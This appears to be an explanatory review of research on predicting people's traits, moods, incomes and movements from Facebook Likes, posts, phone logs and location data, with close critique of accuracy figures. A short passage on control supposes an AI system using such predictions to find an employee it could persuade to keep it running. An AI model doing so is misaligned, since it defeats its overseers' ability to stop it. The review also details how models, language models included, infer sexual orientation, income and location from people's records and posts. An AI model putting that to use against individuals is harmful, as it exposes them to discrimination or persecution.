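# Predicting individuals from social-network, smartphone and sensor data, and the concerns about control

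## Behavioural data and how predictions about a person are scored

Phones, social networks and many household devices record what people do. Companies, governments and researchers fit statistical models to those records to estimate things the records do not contain, such as a person's age, politics, mood tonight, location tomorrow or next purchase. Medical researchers call this digital phenotyping, and advertisers call their version behavioural targeting. One worry is that whoever holds the predictions can use them to steer the people they describe. Another is that advanced AI systems with the same knowledge of people would be harder to control. How seriously to take either worry depends partly on how accurate the predictions are, and the accuracy figures in this literature are easy to misread.

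Psychologists had already inferred traits from writing samples and from the look of people's bedrooms and offices, and linguists had studied the differences between men's and women's language for decades. Digital records made it easy to do the same for millions of people at once. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, found 327 papers, published up to October 2018, that inferred demographic facts automatically from digital traces. Of these, 241 predicted gender and 157 predicted age, but only seven predicted sexual orientation. A single series of annual workshops, where teams competed on shared datasets, produced 105 of the gender papers.

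### What people volunteer, what devices observe, what models infer

The World Economic Forum's *Personal Data* (2011) sorts personal data by where they come from. Volunteered data are what people explicitly share, such as a social network profile. Observed data come from recording what people do, as when a phone network logs a handset's location. Inferred data, such as credit scores, come from analysing the other two. The OECD's *Understanding enhanced access to and sharing of data* adds acquired data, which a company buys or licenses from someone else, often a data broker (a company that collects and sells records about people who are not its customers).

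"Behavioural data" here means records a device or service makes of what a person did, rather than answers the person gave about themselves. An "inferred attribute" is a fact about a person that someone estimated from other records and that the person never disclosed.

Someone who presses Like on a band's page volunteers an opinion about the band but not their politics, which a model may still estimate from the Like. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, the best-known study of Facebook Likes, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) distinguish between what a service records and what others can statistically predict from the record.

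People are also more aware of some of these kinds of data than others. Adapting a 2014 scheme, the OECD rates awareness as high when someone fills in a registration form, medium when they use a loyalty card or switch on a location sensor, and low when a website times how long they pause over part of the screen. It also rates awareness as low for fraud scores and predictions of college success. These ratings are expert classifications and are not based on a survey. The distinction between kinds of data also matters legally, because European regulators have interpreted the right to take one's data to another company as covering volunteered and observed data but not inferred data.

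In December 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition regulator, ordered nine social media and video companies to describe their practices during 2019 and 2020. The FTC's *Examining the Data Practices of Social Media and Video Streaming Services* (2024) reports that each service tracked between five and 135 measures of how users interacted with it, 28 on average. Most of the companies counted the messages a user sent or received and logged searches, likes, viewing, internet addresses and device details. At least one recorded keystrokes inside its app, which it said helped to detect fraud. Other websites and apps also sent the companies data about what people did there, including people who had no account with the network.

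The companies used this data to infer other attributes, most often a user's age. Some sorted users into interest categories such as "newlyweds" or "divorce support", which come close to stating marital status. Several companies could not give the FTC a full list of the attributes they held, and some sent spreadsheets with thousands of entries. The FTC did not say which company did what, and the practices it describes are now six years old, so its findings show the kinds of data involved but are a poor guide to any one service today.

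Smartphones record other parts of daily life through sensors and software logs. *Passive Sensing of Health Outcomes Through Smartphones* lists a camera, microphone, satellite positioning, accelerometer, gyroscope, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, and light and sound sensors. MobileSens, the research app used in *How smartphone usage correlates with social anxiety and loneliness*, logged the number and direction of calls, the contacts for each text message, every time the screen went on or off, and changes of wallpaper, but not what anyone said or wrote. Stachl, Au and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting personality from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, gathered 25,347,089 logged events from 624 volunteers over 30 days, or about 1,350 events per person per day. Connected sensors in homes, in cars and on wrists also collect data when people aren't carrying their phones.

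### From records to a prediction

Nearly all the studies follow the same procedure, and the phone study by Stachl and colleagues is a convenient case to walk through.

1. **Collect records, and answers to go with them.** The volunteers let an app log their phones and also filled in a personality questionnaire. Without the questionnaire the researchers would have had millions of events and nothing to predict.
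2. **Turn the records into features.** A feature is one number that summarises a person's behaviour, such as outgoing calls per day or the average number of times they unlock the phone. The researchers computed thousands of them.
3. **Fit a model.** In the simplest kind, the predicted score is a weighted sum of the features, and the computer chooses the weights that best match the known answers. A random forest, which did better here, averages the output of many small decision trees and so can pick up combinations of behaviours.
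4. **Test it on people it has not seen.** With thousands of features and only 624 people, a model can match the questionnaire scores by latching on to accidents of the sample. The remedy is to hold some people back, fit the model on the others and score it only on those held back. In the common ten-fold version, which Kosinski and colleagues also used, the researchers split the sample into ten parts and let each part serve once as the test.

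The second step, turning logs into features, involves more judgement than it seems to. *Using Smartphone-Tracked Behavioral Markers to Recognize Depression and Anxiety Symptoms* describes an app that recorded a phone's latitude and longitude at least every ten minutes and noted when each app opened and closed. Software then turned those logs into features such as the percentage of time spent at home. A feature's label is only a researcher's guess at what the number means. One feature is called "app addiction", although, according to the study, nobody knows how it relates to a validated survey or a diagnosis of addiction.

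Older work most often fails at the fourth step. Stachl and colleagues judge that several earlier phone studies probably overestimated how well their models performed. They also compared their own models with a baseline that predicts the average score for everyone, a useful check because a model that cannot beat it gives no useful information about individuals. Even in a clean test, the people held back are volunteers from the same pool as the others, so a good result does not guarantee the same accuracy in another country, a few years later, or among people who would never sign up for such a study.

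Once a model has been fitted to the records and questionnaire answers of a few hundred or a few thousand people, it can be used to estimate the answers of anyone else with the same kind of records.

### Four things to predict

Studies of "predicting people" have quite different targets, and success with one tells you little about the others.

Stable traits, such as extraversion, change slowly, so a model can draw on weeks or years of records. Passing states, such as mood, come and go within hours or days. Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (2024) tried to predict mood in *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*. States are harder to infer from averages, as Zhu, Schoedel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Digital Phenotyping of Lifestyle Profiles and Mental Well-Being in German Adults*. Two people may have identical two-week averages for mobility and phone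 use, even though one repeats the same moderate day while the other alternates between busy, sociable days and sedentary days on the phone. Zhu and colleagues therefore sorted 7,635 days from 553 adults into eight types before sorting the people.

*Mobile Data Collection* stresses that a pattern found between people may not hold within one person, and may even reverse. For example, people who walk a lot could be happier on average than people who do not, even if no walker feels better on days with more walking. A model fitted on differences between people would then wrongly predict that a person feels better on the days they walk more.

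An even narrower target is whether a person will do a particular thing at a particular moment. *Never miss a beep* tried to predict whether a participant would respond to a particular short questionnaire sent to their phone, using 402 features of the person, the situation and recent behaviour. Most commercial prediction also targets single acts, since advertisers want to know whether someone will click.

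Predictions of group averages differ from the others because they need no knowledge of any individual. Hinds and Joinson mention forecasts of flu, film revenue and elections from online data. If the errors for different people are independent, most of them cancel, so averaging over 10,000 people shrinks the random error a hundredfold. Shared errors do not cancel, so a sample of keen social media users will misrepresent the electorate however large it is. The accuracy of an election forecast therefore doesn't show whether anyone can predict how a given voter will vote.

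### Reading the scores

The usual measure of how well a model predicts a yes-or-no attribute is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the attribute than to a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

Kosinski and colleagues write that their model correctly distinguished gay from straight men "in 88% of cases". Each case is a pair of men, exactly one of whom is gay, so the figure is not the share of people classified correctly. *Toward Psychoinformatics* reports the study's results as predictions that succeed in more than 80% of cases, without mentioning the pairs. In practice, people would use such a model on a whole population, where the base rate matters, meaning the share of the population that has the attribute. In that study, 4.3% of the men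 were gay.

A user of the model usually wants to know its precision, the share of flagged people who have the attribute. This can be far lower than the AUC. If the model's scores form bell curves of equal width in the groups with and without the attribute, an AUC of 0.88 allows a cut-off that catches about 80% of those with the attribute and wrongly flags about 20% of everyone else. Among 1,000 men, 43 have the attribute. The model flags 34 of them and 194 of the other 957, so its precision is 34 out of 228, or 15%.

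A stricter cut-off that wrongly flags only 1% of the others raises precision to a little over half, but the model then misses three-quarters of the men it is meant to identify. If the base rate had been 50%, the same model would have had a precision of 80% at the first cut-off. Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is misleading here because a model that answers no for every man scores 95.7%.

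For attributes that come in degrees, such as extraversion or age, researchers report the correlation, r, between predicted and measured values. It runs from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variance between people that the predictions account for. An r of 0.4 therefore accounts for 16% of the variance, and *Toward Psychoinformatics* interprets correlations of this size between Likes and personality tests in this way.

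Sixteen per cent is hard to picture, so it helps to turn r into a question about pairs. Assume that predicted and measured scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (each forms a bell curve, and together they scatter in a tilted ellipse). Take two people at random. The gap between their predicted scores and the gap between their measured scores also have correlation r, and the model ranks the two correctly when both gaps have the same sign. For normal variables the chance of that is

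1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

With r = 0.4, the arcsine is 0.412 radians, and dividing by π gives 0.131. Adding the 0.5 expected from random guessing gives 0.631, so the model puts the pair in the right order about 63% of the time.

A model whose predictions correlate with actual scores at r = 0.4 is weak evidence about one person. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, like most IQ tests, guessing the average for everyone gives a typical error of 15 points, and the model reduces it only to 13.7. The same model is much more useful for sorting a large group. The tenth of the population with the highest predicted scores will average 0.7 standard deviations above the mean, and about 77% of them will be above average. That may be accurate enough for an advertiser who can tolerate being wrong about a quarter of the audience, but a court or an employer should not rely on it to decide about one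 person.

### Two meanings of control

In one sense of the word "control", a platform, employer or state controls people when it holds predictions about them. The preface to the FTC report makes a claim of this sort when it calls "Predicting, shaping, and monetizing human behavior" extremely profitable. These are three different activities, and each needs separate evidence. The FTC documents the collection of data and the sale of advertising at length, but a company's ability to predict what someone will do does not show that it can change what they do.

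Loss of control can also mean that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it, and they cannot correct or stop it. Such a system might use predictions about people to work out, for instance, which employee it could persuade to leave it running.

A company can steer its users without anyone losing control of software, because the software may do exactly what the company intends. An AI system might also get past its operators through a flaw in their computers, without any information about them as people. Supporting the worry about steering users requires evidence that holding predictions lets someone change what people do. For the worry about losing control of AI, the evidence must show that such predictions would give a system leverage (the ability to direct what people or institutions do) that its operators could not take back.

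## Inferring traits from likes, posts and phone logs

In their 2013 study, Kosinski and colleagues used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers to predict about twenty things, including age, politics and whether a volunteer's parents had separated. The volunteers had installed myPersonality, a Facebook app that one of the researchers owned.

### From 55,814 Likes to 100 numbers

The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, with a 1 in each cell where the person had pressed that Like and a 0 elsewhere. The average volunteer had 170 Likes, so only about three cells in a thousand held a 1. The table was too sparse for a regression with one weight per column. For example, only 1,211 volunteers had said whether they smoked, and the average page would have had about four fans among them.

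They therefore compressed the table with singular value decomposition, a method that finds columns that tend to go together. This produced 100 components, each a weighted combination of all the Likes. Someone who likes several heavy metal bands scores high on any component that picks out metal fans, even if they never liked the band that best predicts the trait.

The last step was regression. For age, the model is

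age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀,

where the Cs are a person's component scores, the βs are the weights and α is a constant. For yes-or-no attributes the researchers used logistic regression, which turns the same kind of weighted sum into a probability. They kept only 30 components for sexual orientation, drug use and parental separation, because they had the answers for fewer people.

The AUC was 0.95 for distinguishing African American from white volunteers, 0.93 for men from women, 0.88 for gay from straight men, 0.85 for Democrats from Republicans and 0.82 for Christians from Muslims. It was 0.75 for gay from straight women, and between 0.65 and 0.73 for relationship status and for drinking, smoking and drug use. It was 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, for whether a volunteer's parents had stayed together until the volunteer turned 21.

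Few of the predictions relied on pages that explicitly revealed the trait. Fewer than 5% of the volunteers whom the researchers counted as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model used popular pages, such as "Britney Spears", that are each weak evidence. Some pages had no obvious connection to the trait they predicted, such as "Curly Fries", which was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Avoiding revealing pages is therefore poor protection, since nobody can know in advance which pages are revealing.

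To see how much data the model needed, the researchers took 500 people with at least 300 Likes each and tested it on random subsets of their Likes. Predictions from a single Like were better than chance, so a company can make a rough guess about someone it has barely observed. Each further Like improved the predictions less than the one before.

### Who gets flagged

As the previous section showed, the low base rate lowers the precision of the sexual orientation model. Among 10,000 men, a cut-off that wrongly flags 10% of straight men gives 279 correct flags and 957 false ones, a precision of about 23%.

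Such a list can do harm even when its precision is low. Kosinski and colleagues cite a US retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. If an unmarried woman's family considers pregnancy outside marriage unacceptable, vouchers for maternity clothes could put her in danger even if she is not pregnant. In a country that persecutes gay men, the 957 men listed wrongly would be at risk along with the 279 listed correctly, and a man cannot easily disprove something that he never said and that no record contains.

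The labels are uncertain too. The researchers took sexual orientation from the "Interested in" field on people's profiles, so they counted a gay man as straight if he had publicly listed women. Some of the men whom the model seemed to mislabel as gay may therefore be gay. The study also cannot show how well the model works on men who hide their orientation, who would be hurt most by a correct prediction.

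### Checking predictions against a questionnaire

Age was the easiest numeric attribute to predict (r = 0.75). Most of the others were psychological. Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (whose opposite is emotional stability). Likes predicted openness at 0.43, extraversion at 0.40 and intelligence at 0.39. Satisfaction with life was the hardest to predict, at 0.17, which means that Likes explained less than 3% of its variance.

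The questionnaire scores used to test these predictions are unreliable. When the same people took the openness questionnaire twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.50. Kosinski and colleagues conclude that someone's Likes are roughly as informative about openness as their test score. The two do predict a later test score about equally well, but the comparison overstates how informative Likes are, because the questionnaire had only 20 items for all five traits and measured openness badly. For the other traits, the model's correlations were about half as high as those between two sittings of the questionnaire.

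If the questionnaire's errors are random, there is a standard correction:

observed r = true r × √reliability.

With a reliability of 0.50, even perfect predictions of people's openness would correlate at only 0.71 with their measured scores. The observed 0.43 then implies a correlation of about 0.61 with the underlying trait, so the models may be more accurate than they appear. But this correction only accounts for random error. If people tend to overstate how conscientious they are, a model trained on their answers will overstate it too.

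### Phone logs

Phones record much more than Likes do, so they might allow better predictions. The month-long phone study by Stachl and colleagues is the most thorough test of this described here. They tried to predict 35 scores (the Big Five and 30 narrower facets) from six kinds of behaviour: communication, music, app use, movement, overall phone activity, and the balance of day and night use. Their models beat the baseline for 20 of the 35.

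The median correlations in the abstract, 0.37 for broad traits and 0.40 for facets, are for the best-predicted trait, extraversion, and the best-predicted facet, sociableness. The medians were taken across repeated tests of the same model on different splits of the sample, rather than across traits. Conscientiousness reached 0.31 and openness 0.29. Agreeableness was not predictable (0.05), and for emotional stability the model beat the baseline on only two of the six facets. Marengo, Elhai and Montag (2023), in *Predicting Big Five personality traits from smartphone data*, quote the 0.37 as if it covered personality in general.

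Some of the useful behaviours are unsurprising. Extraverts made more calls and opened WhatsApp more often. Conscientious people started and stopped using their phones earlier in the day and used more weather apps and timers. One of the odder signals was the battery level at which people unplugged their phones. The model predicted more love of order for those who averaged above 60%. Stachl and colleagues warn against generalising such single effects beyond their sample.

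Marengo and colleagues pooled 21 smartphone studies and found a correlation of 0.35 for extraversion and 0.23 to 0.25 for the other four traits. Even these modest figures may be too high. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, which suggests that small studies with weak results go unpublished. The meta-analysis used the accuracy of a predictive model for only four of the 21 studies. For the other 17, it used the strongest correlation between a trait and any single phone feature, ignoring its sign.

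The strongest of many correlations will usually be positive even when none of the features is related to the trait. With 50 unrelated features and 100 participants, the largest correlation would typically be about 0.25 by chance. With 387 participants, the average sample size in the meta-analysis, it would be about 0.13. This may partly explain why the correlation for agreeableness is 0.24 in the meta-analysis but almost zero in the careful test by Stachl and colleagues.

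### Computers against friends and spouses

The claim that a computer knows you better than your friends do comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Wu, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015). The researchers drew on 86,220 volunteers who had filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire, and compared predictions from Likes with judgments by people who knew them. They report a correlation of 0.56 for the computer, higher than for Facebook friends. According to Stanford University (2015), where one of the researchers worked, only a spouse came close to the computer.

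"Accurate" here mainly means agreeing with what the volunteers said about themselves. A friend who thinks you are less agreeable than you claim counts as wrong, even if the friend is right. The researchers had also fitted the computer to thousands of these self-descriptions, while the friends had no comparable training. The computer also did better than the friends on the other criteria Wu and colleagues used.

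The wider literature suggests that people judge personality more accurately than computers do. *Digital data and personality* (2024) pooled 30 samples in which people judged other people's personalities, and found correlations with self-reports from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness. For computers, the correlation across 42 studies was 0.30. The two groups of studies used different people and methods, so this comparison is imperfect too. Still, it would be unwise to conclude from Wu and colleagues' result that computers are generally the better judges of character. Their real advantage is that a program can assess millions of strangers.

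### Income from a Facebook profile

Advertisers and recruiters would like to know people's incomes, but most people keep them private. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) analysed the profiles of 2,623 American Facebook users who had reported what they earned in 2014. These users averaged 822 Likes each, almost five times as many as the volunteers in the 2013 study.

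Income predicted from likes correlated with actual income at only 0.27, compared with 0.41 for posts and 0.43 for the two combined. People on high incomes wrote about holidays, flights and beaches, while people on low incomes swore more and wrote more about themselves.

The study is valuable because the researchers also tested how well they could predict income from details collected on an ordinary form. Age, gender, ethnicity, education, industry and the average income of the person's postcode predicted income with a correlation of 0.42, about as well as the whole Facebook profile. Adding Likes to these details made no difference. Adding posts raised the correlation to 0.48, which increased the variance explained from about 18% to 23%. Few of the personality studies make this comparison, and without it a reader can't tell how much of a model's success comes from simply inferring someone's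 age and sex.

### Attributes from what people write

All of these methods need thousands of people whose answers the researchers already know, but large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) asked nine of these models to infer Reddit users' age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, income, location and place of birth from comments by 520 users. In their opening example, someone complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 places them in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

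The best model's first prediction was right about 85% of the time, and one of its top three was right 95% of the time. It cost 1/100 as much as human labellers and took 1/240 as long.

The 85% measures agreement with an answer key that the researchers wrote by reading the profiles, so an answer counted as right if it matched a careful human reader's, even if that reader was wrong. They drew the comments from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. Even so, they could fill in only 1,184 of the 4,160 possible answers (eight for each of 520 users), and they rated about three-quarters of those at the two easiest of five levels of difficulty. The figure therefore does not mean that a model can work out 85% of the facts about a random Reddit user. However, the models had only the comments, while the readers could also see which forum each comment came from and search the web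 for the hardest cases.

Staab and colleagues withheld the profiles because they are too sensitive, so outsiders cannot rerun the test on the same people. *SPARC* (2026) describes two substitutes. RedDust covers more than 300,000 Reddit users who stated things about themselves, such as their profession. SynthPAI contains over 7,800 comments that language models wrote while posing as invented people. These comments expose no real person's private information, but *AccretionLink* (2026) cautions that results on SynthPAI may not carry over to human writing. Its check on real people used only 142 Twitter profiles from 2015.

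Recent studies also differ in whether the model may decline to answer. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adapts the prompt from Staab and colleagues and always asks for three guesses. One of the prompts in *GraphProfiler* (2026) tells the model to answer "Unknown" when the texts do not support an inference, and not to guess from stereotypes. This matters outside the laboratory, where most people will have revealed nothing about most attributes, but a model that must always guess will still produce a profile of them.

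Simple methods can also pick up some of these signals. In *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), logistic regression and decision trees often predicted the gender, country and personality type of Reddit commenters better than a naive guess, but the results varied a lot between forums.

### Has accuracy risen since 2013?

There is little sign of it for personality. The table gives correlations with self-reported traits. The trait-by-trait figures for the three Likes studies come from *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020), which also covers a 2018 study by Nave and colleagues. Those for Azucar and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis of social media come from *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* (Panfilova and Turdakov, 2024).

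| Data | Sample | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes, 2013 (Kosinski and colleagues) | 54,373 people | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Likes, 2015 (Wu and colleagues) | 1,919 people | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Likes, 2018 (Nave and colleagues) | 21,929 people | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Social media, 2018 (Azucar and colleagues) | meta-analysis | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
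| Phone logs, 2020 (Stachl and colleagues) | 624 people | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.05 | not above baseline |
| Phone logs, 2023 (Marengo and colleagues) | 21 studies | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The 2015 figures average 0.43, well below that paper's headline figure of 0.56, so the headline figure is not good evidence of progress since the 2013 results. Marengo and Montag's overall figure for Facebook was 0.34, which they consider useful for groups but not for assessing individuals. Marengo and colleagues found no trend by publication year in the smartphone studies for any trait.

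A serious weakness of these comparisons is that 17 of the 23 Facebook studies Marengo and Montag pooled used data from the same app, myPersonality, which collected it between 2007 and 2012. Results from newer methods on old data are weak evidence of what a company could do with today's records. Facebook has since closed the channels through which independent researchers collected such data, so outsiders cannot check how well the company's own models work. Old records do seem to keep some value, since Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, found that Likes from up to ten years earlier still correlated with 601 users' answers to a personality questionnaire.

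Panfilova and Turdakov cite much higher figures, for a neural network that reportedly classified people on the Big Five with 89% to 94% accuracy. If that means placing people correctly in the upper or lower half of each trait, the formula for ranking pairs in the previous section also applies, and 90% accuracy would require a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and measured scores. When people retook the 2013 openness questionnaire, their two scores correlated at only 0.50. The reported accuracies are more likely to come from leakage between the training and test data, or from groups of very unequal size, than from a breakthrough.

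The evidence for progress is stronger for text. Staab and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on a 2018 dataset from PAN, a yearly competition in guessing authors' attributes, which includes the correct answers. GPT-4 beat all earlier methods by a clear margin. However, more detail about a person does not always help a language model. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) had models simulate consumers and found that age and gender alone gave better predictions than full customer profiles.

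The larger change since 2013 is that inferring traits takes less preparation. Kosinski and colleagues needed tens of thousands of volunteers, their test results and a model for each attribute. Someone with access to a language model needs only a person's posts and a prompt, and can ask about attributes for which nobody has collected training data.

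## How predictable movements, choices and life outcomes are

Knowing that someone is an extravert does little to predict where they will be at three o'clock tomorrow or whether they will lose their job next year. Researchers have tried to predict such things directly from movement histories, surveys, interviews and national registers. Some published figures exceed 90%, while others are barely better than guessing the average. Most of this difference comes from what the researchers chose to predict.

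### Where the 93% comes from

A widely quoted result is that human movement is 93% predictable. *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility* (Cuttone, Lehmann and González, 2016) traces the figure to a 2010 study by Song and colleagues, which used three months of mobile phone billing records. The records showed the nearest tower each time a customer used their phone, and a tower covers about 3 square kilometres on average. From roughly 10 million customers, the researchers picked 50,000 who had been near more than two towers and used their phones at least once every two hours on average. They then dropped the 5,000 with the most gaps in their records.

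The 93% is a predictability limit, meaning the best accuracy any method could reach on a given task from given information. *An entropy-based approach to the study of human mobility and behavior* formally defines this limit as the probability of the most likely next place given a person's history, averaged over all possible histories.

To estimate this limit, the researchers began with entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question. If someone splits their time equally among eight places, finding them takes three questions, so the entropy is 3 bits. The researchers calculated three versions for each customer:

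- Random entropy is log2(N), where N is the number of places the person visits. It was typically about 6 bits, equivalent to a free choice among 64 places.
- Uncorrelated entropy is −Σ p log2(p), where p is the share of the person's recorded visits that falls at each place. It is lower for someone who is nearly always at home.
- Actual entropy also takes into account the order of the visits and the time spent at each place. It was typically about 0.8 bits, which is less uncertainty than a coin toss between two places.

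They estimated the actual entropy with a method from file compression. The estimate is lower when more of a person's record repeats earlier parts.

The next step turns entropy into accuracy. Suppose the best guess about someone's location is right with probability Π. For a given Π, uncertainty is greatest when the other N − 1 places are all equally likely, and in that case

S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log2(N − 1),

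where S is the entropy and H(Π) = −Π log2(Π) − (1 − Π) log2(1 − Π). Real people's other places are not equally likely, so their true Π can be lower than the solution of this equation but not higher. This is Fano's inequality.

For a typical customer, S is 0.8 bits and N is 64, so log2(N − 1) is 5.98. Setting Π to 0.90 gives 0.47 + 0.60 = 1.07 bits, which is too high, and setting it to 0.95 gives 0.29 + 0.30 = 0.59 bits, which is too low. At 0.93 the sum is 0.366 + 0.418 = 0.784 bits, so the exact solution is just under 0.93.

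The limit on predictability was 93% when calculated from the actual entropy, but typically only about 30% when calculated from the uncorrelated entropy, which reflects how often a person visits each place but ignores the timing and order of visits. Most of the predictability therefore comes from timing and order. The 93% limit varied surprisingly little between people, even between those who stayed within about 10 kilometres and those who regularly travelled hundreds.

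### What the 93% does not mean

The 93% figure is an upper bound on how predictable movement is, not the success rate of any actual model, so the unpredictable part could be much larger than 7%. *Predicting Next Useful Location With Context-Awareness* (2024) misreads the figure as meaning that the remaining 7% of movement is random.

The data also lacked a typical customer's location for about 70% of the hours. The researchers extrapolated to what the entropy would have been without gaps, and checked the method on 100 people whose phones reported a location every hour.

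A simple rule, guessing the place where a person most often is at that hour of the week, was right about 70% of the time, and about 90% of the time at night, when most people are at home. The 70% figure is slightly too high because the rule was scored on the same observations used to find each person's usual place. Three months contain about 13 Mondays, so with 70% of the hours missing, the usual place for nine o'clock on a Monday is based on only about four observations.

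Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016), in *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, found that a high limit on predictability can largely reflect people staying where they are. They used location traces from 604 participants in a Copenhagen phone study, most of them students at one technical university. With one-hour time steps and squares 1.7 kilometres wide, close to the 2010 set-up, the upper limit on prediction accuracy was 95.5%, but always predicting that people would stay put was right 88.3% of the time. Shorter time steps or larger squares push the limit towards 100%, since hardly anyone leaves a large square within a few minutes.

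They therefore excluded the time people spent staying in one place, by listing each person's stops in order and trying to predict the next one. The upper limit on accuracy fell to 71.1%. A rule that predicts the place that has most often followed the current one was right only 39.8% of the time.

Cuttone and colleagues got similar results from a similar analysis of 454 people in the same Copenhagen project. Because the participants overlap, this is more a check on the method than independent evidence about people in general. Students may also keep less regular hours than office workers.

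| What the model must predict | People | Limit | Simple rule and its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-tower area, hour by hour | 45,000 phone customers | 93% | Usual place for that hour: 70% |
| 1.7 km square, next hour | 604 (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | 95.5% | Stays put: 88.3% |
| 50 m square, next 15 minutes | 454 (Cuttone and colleagues) | 95% | Stays put: about 70% |
| Next place | 604 (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | 71.1% | Most frequent next place: 39.8% |
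| Next place | 454 (Cuttone and colleagues) | 68% | Most frequent next place: about 40% |

The next place is hard to predict partly because people often go somewhere new. Cuttone and colleagues found that 20–25% of moves were to places the person had not visited earlier in the study. Over a year, participants went to about 200 places and visited around 70% of them only once. A model that chooses only from a person's past places will be wrong on every move to a new one, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75–80%.

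It is also hard to predict when someone is about to go somewhere new. The best models scored 41%, which is presumably a measure of how well they identified moves to new places. The paper calls this accuracy, but it cannot be accuracy in the ordinary sense, because a rule that never predicts a new place would be right at least 75% of the time.

Errors also accumulate over a day. The participants made about three stops a day. If a model predicts each stop correctly 40% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts all three correctly on about 6% of days. At the 71% limit, it would do so on about 36% of days.

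In Ikanovic and Mollgaard's data, people who divided their time among more places were less predictable (r = −0.26), as were extraverts, though only slightly (r = −0.13). Distance travelled made no difference to predictability.

### Is the limit itself reliable?

In *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility*, Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2019) used the usual method to calculate upper limits on how accurately people's movements can be predicted. For three sets of location data, the limits were 50%, 65% and 43%. Recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence step by step and carry information forward, then reached 72%, 72% and 66%, so the calculated limits were too low.

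Kulkarni and colleagues blame the entropy estimate, because the compression method misses links between visits far apart in the record. It therefore overstates the uncertainty and sets the limit on predictability too low. Their table of earlier work includes another case, from 2013, in which a model that used only the current location scored 91%, above the limit of 88%.

Short location records make people look more regular than they are. De Sojo, Lehmann and Alessandretti (2026), in *The limits of visitation entropy as a summary of mobility patterns*, studied 543,155 smartphone users in ten countries. In a month, the typical user made 77 visits to 19 places, which is too few visits to capture the places a person rarely goes. The number of visits and the number of different places together explained 90.7% of the differences between people in uncorrelated entropy, a measure of how evenly someone's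 visits are spread across places, ignoring their order.

Differences in the amount of data can distort comparisons between groups. Women in the data had about 5% higher entropy than men, but the gap shrank to about 1% when the researchers compared men and women with similar numbers of visits and places. They found similar problems with the entropy measure that accounts for the order of visits. A company that ranked its customers by predictability would therefore partly be ranking them by how much data it had collected on each.

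Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *BER-PEF*, use the Bayes error rate, which is the error rate of the best possible prediction rule, instead of entropy. Suppose that people with a certain recent history go to the office next 60% of the time. The best rule always predicts the office after that history and is wrong 40% of the time. The Bayes error rate is the average of such errors over all histories, and the predictability limit is 1 minus that rate.

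Several methods estimate how predictable movements are by comparing similar location histories. If near-identical histories are often followed by different places, no rule that relies on those histories can predict the next place well.

Nobody knows the true limit for real people, so Xu and colleagues tested the estimates by replacing a growing share of the correct answers with random ones, which should make a good estimate fall by a corresponding amount. On check-ins from New York and Tokyo, they compared the estimates with the accuracy of the best of three prediction models. The compression-based estimate was too high by 44 percentage points on average, while the best new estimate was off by about 1 point.

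It is odd, though, to judge an estimated limit by how close it is to the accuracy of current models, because a much better model would show that the estimate was too low. The new method is more useful for making explicit that the limit depends on the model's inputs. When Xu and colleagues added the time of each visit and the type of place to a model's inputs, its accuracy rose from about 36% to 40% in New York and from 35% to as much as 41% in Tokyo.

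### Predicting how a life will go

The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, tested whether researchers could predict life outcomes, including rare events such as job loss and eviction. It drew on a study that had followed more than 4,000 American children and their families since the children's birth. The organisers gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables per family, collected up to the child's ninth year, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and persistence, the household's material hardship and eviction, and the main caregiver's job loss and participation in job training.

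The best models explained about 20% of the variance in material hardship and grades, and about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. For grades, that is a correlation of about 0.45, so a model would rank two children correctly by grades about 65% of the time. The organisers' benchmark, a regression with only four variables, did nearly as well as the best entries.

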